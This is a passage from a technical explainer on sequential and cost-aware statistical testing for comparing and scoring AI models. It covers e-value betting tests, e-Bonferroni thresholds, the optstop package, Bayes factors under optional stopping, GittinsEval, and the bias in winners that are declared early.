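| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 1,488 | 598 | 604 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 388 | 286 | 260 |

The paper's main reported saving is 70%, from 2,000 trials to 598. Most of it comes from partial credit, not from N-SCORE's way of betting, since an older test based on Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's method did about as well. The saving also depends on how many trials were originally planned, and the authors call the choice of 50 runs per policy on real robots arbitrary.

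Partial credit also changes what the test measures, because a policy can complete more steps on average and still finish the whole task less often. The team should use partial credit only if it cares about the average score.

When trials were scored only as success or failure, STEP still needed fewer of them than N-SCORE. Snyder and colleagues attribute this to the error allowance that anytime-valid tests leave unused.

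Adapting the bets to the deadline can recover some of the lost power while keeping the guarantee. Suppose a candidate has a wealth of 150, needs 200, and has one item left. A win would bring it to only 180 with a betting fraction of 0.2, but to exactly 200 with a fraction of one third. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) trains betting policies for this situation, although they are harder to interpret than simple rules.

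### Too few discordant items

No choice of bets can make up for a lack of data. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Rui Gao compared ways of generating answers with Qwen2.5 language models, such as giving the first answer or sampling several. An answer counted only if it was correct and arrived before a deadline. The apparent leader changed with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached an e-value of 20. The largest e-value was 3.675, from a comparison in which the two methods' results differed on only three of 120 prompts.

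Even a bettor who staked everything and won all three bets would have reached only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A fixed-sample test would not have helped either, since three wins and no losses give an exact p-value of 1/8.

Reaching the threshold of 20 takes at least five discordant prompts. If 3 in every 120 prompts are discordant, a comparison needs about 200 prompts, even if the same method wins every time. The full study had 72 comparisons (six pairs of methods, four tasks and three deadlines), which raised e-Bonferroni's threshold to 1,440. Reaching that takes at least 11 wins, or about 440 prompts per comparison. A team can estimate this before testing from a rough guess at the share of discordant prompts.

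### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Some evaluators want to measure a model's score rather than compare it with another model's. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a Python package from the UK AI Security Institute for this purpose. It calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability according to a Bayesian model. By default, the probability is 97%, and testing stops once the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. Testing can also stop when more data no longer narrows the interval much.

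If a model has failed every attempt so far, the interval for its success rate can quickly become narrow and close to zero, even though the model may occasionally succeed. This matters in tests for dangerous capabilities. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times its actual width, so testing continues for longer.

In nine trials of the package, the full plan was to ask roughly 200 questions ten times each. Stopping early reduced the number of answers needed by 57% to 97%, and the score differed from the full run's by at most 2.2 points. The largest savings were for graded scores. Part of the saving comes from the ten repetitions, which many evaluations would not plan. The trials compared early stopping only with the full run, so they don't show whether the questions represented a wider population well.

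The intervals can be too narrow. In a simulation with right-or-wrong scores, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch states that the method guarantees the width of the interval, not how often it contains the true value.

This rule does not suit the team's question well. If the reference model and candidate A each had a perfectly centred interval 5 points wide, the two intervals would just touch. Estimating the scores separately also gives up the advantage of pairing.

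### When a Bayesian rule also limits false winners

Pilditch notes that, for a given model and prior, a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data, not on why testing stopped. This doesn't mean that a Bayesian stopping rule limits false winners. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* points out that even Bayes factors withstand optional stopping only under certain conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

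A Bayes factor for two hypotheses is the same ratio of probabilities that Wald's test uses, so it also corresponds to a bet. If the hypotheses are that the candidate wins a share θ of discordant items and that it wins half of them, the betting fraction is 2θ − 1.

The average wealth of Khosravi and Huo's five bettors is therefore a Bayes factor whose prior gives equal weight to win rates of 51.5%, 53%, 56%, 62.5% and 75%. So a Bayes factor threshold of 20 for one candidate, or 200 for each of ten, limits false winners just as the same threshold on the bettors' average wealth does.

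The limit can fail if the team decides when to stop based on the probability that the candidate is better. Suppose the team starts by treating every win rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and stops when this probability reaches 95%. After a few dozen discordant items, this rule is nearly the same as stopping when z passes 1.645. Every tied candidate will pass if testing continues long enough.

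The 95% figure would still be correct on average if the candidates' true win rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Exact ties would then almost never occur, but eight of the team's ten candidates are tied. Even a prior that describes a typical set of candidates well can give far too many false winners in a particular set.

### Weighing accuracy against the cost of testing

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) presents GittinsEval, a method designed to maximize the expected score of the chosen model minus the cost of testing. It isn't designed to limit false winners. The user has to decide how much a point of accuracy is worth.

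The method gives each model an index that combines its estimated score with the value of learning more. Suppose a model's estimated score is 70%, and one more batch of questions would raise or lower the estimate by two points with equal probability. The batch costs as much as 0.2 points of accuracy are worth. If the best alternative scores α, between 68% and 72%, then testing and choosing the better option is worth

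0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × α − 0.2.

This equals α when α is 71.6, so the model's index is 71.6. The batch is worth running if the best alternative scores below 71.6%. GittinsEval always tests the model with the highest index, and stops when that model has already answered every question.

In experiments on four benchmarks, the method often needed 1% to 2% of the resources of a full evaluation to find a model almost as good as the best. With a suitable weight on accuracy, its stopping rule usually ended testing after using 1% to 10% of those resources.

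The proof that this strategy is optimal assumes that the models' scores are independent and that the chosen model must complete the benchmark. But in practice, GittinsEval can recommend a model that has answered only some of the questions. Because the method assumes independence, it also doesn't benefit from pairing.

Ties between models take a lot of testing with e-Bonferroni but little with GittinsEval, because choosing either of two equally good models loses no accuracy. For the same reason, GittinsEval may replace the reference model with one that is no better. The team could make this less likely by adding a few points to the reference model's score to account for the drawbacks of switching.

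A developer choosing among hundreds of prompts for the same model would reasonably prefer GittinsEval, because switching prompts takes almost no work and a useless switch does little harm. A team that needs weeks of engineering for each switch, or that wants to publish a claim that a candidate is better, has more reason to limit false winners. An evaluator who has to report how often a model succeeds needs a precise estimate, whichever model is ahead.

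### Why an early winner looks better than it is

When a candidate wins early under e-Bonferroni, its measured advantage is larger than its true one, as happens at Pocock's first look. The table shows the lead that A, whose true advantage is 5 points, needs to pass e-Bonferroni after different numbers of items. The betting fraction is 0.2, and 25% of items are discordant.

| Items when A passes | Lead needed | Observed advantage |
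|---|---|---|
| 300 | 34 | 11.3 points |
| 600 | 42 | 7.0 points |
| 1,000 | 52 | 5.2 points |
| 1,500 | 64 | 4.3 points |

When A wins late, its observed advantage is slightly smaller than its true advantage, but this doesn't fully offset the overestimates from early wins. Across all runs in which A wins within 1,500 items, its observed advantage averages about 6.4 points.

Part of this bias comes from considering only winners, which also biases fixed-sample results. When A passes the fixed test at 1,156 items, its observed advantage averages about 5.5 points. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes the same effect in an analysis of 23,551 medical trials. Among those with p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time.

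A confidence sequence remains valid when testing stops early, but if it uses the same bets as the test, its lower limit is barely above zero when a candidate passes. The team then knows that the candidate is better, but not whether the improvement is large enough to justify switching.

The team can estimate the advantage without this bias by running the winner and the reference model on a fixed number of new items and using only those results. With 1,000 new items, the standard error of A's advantage would be about 1.6 points. B usually wins after about 160 items, so the team could do this for B and still use about as many items as the original fixed-sample plan.
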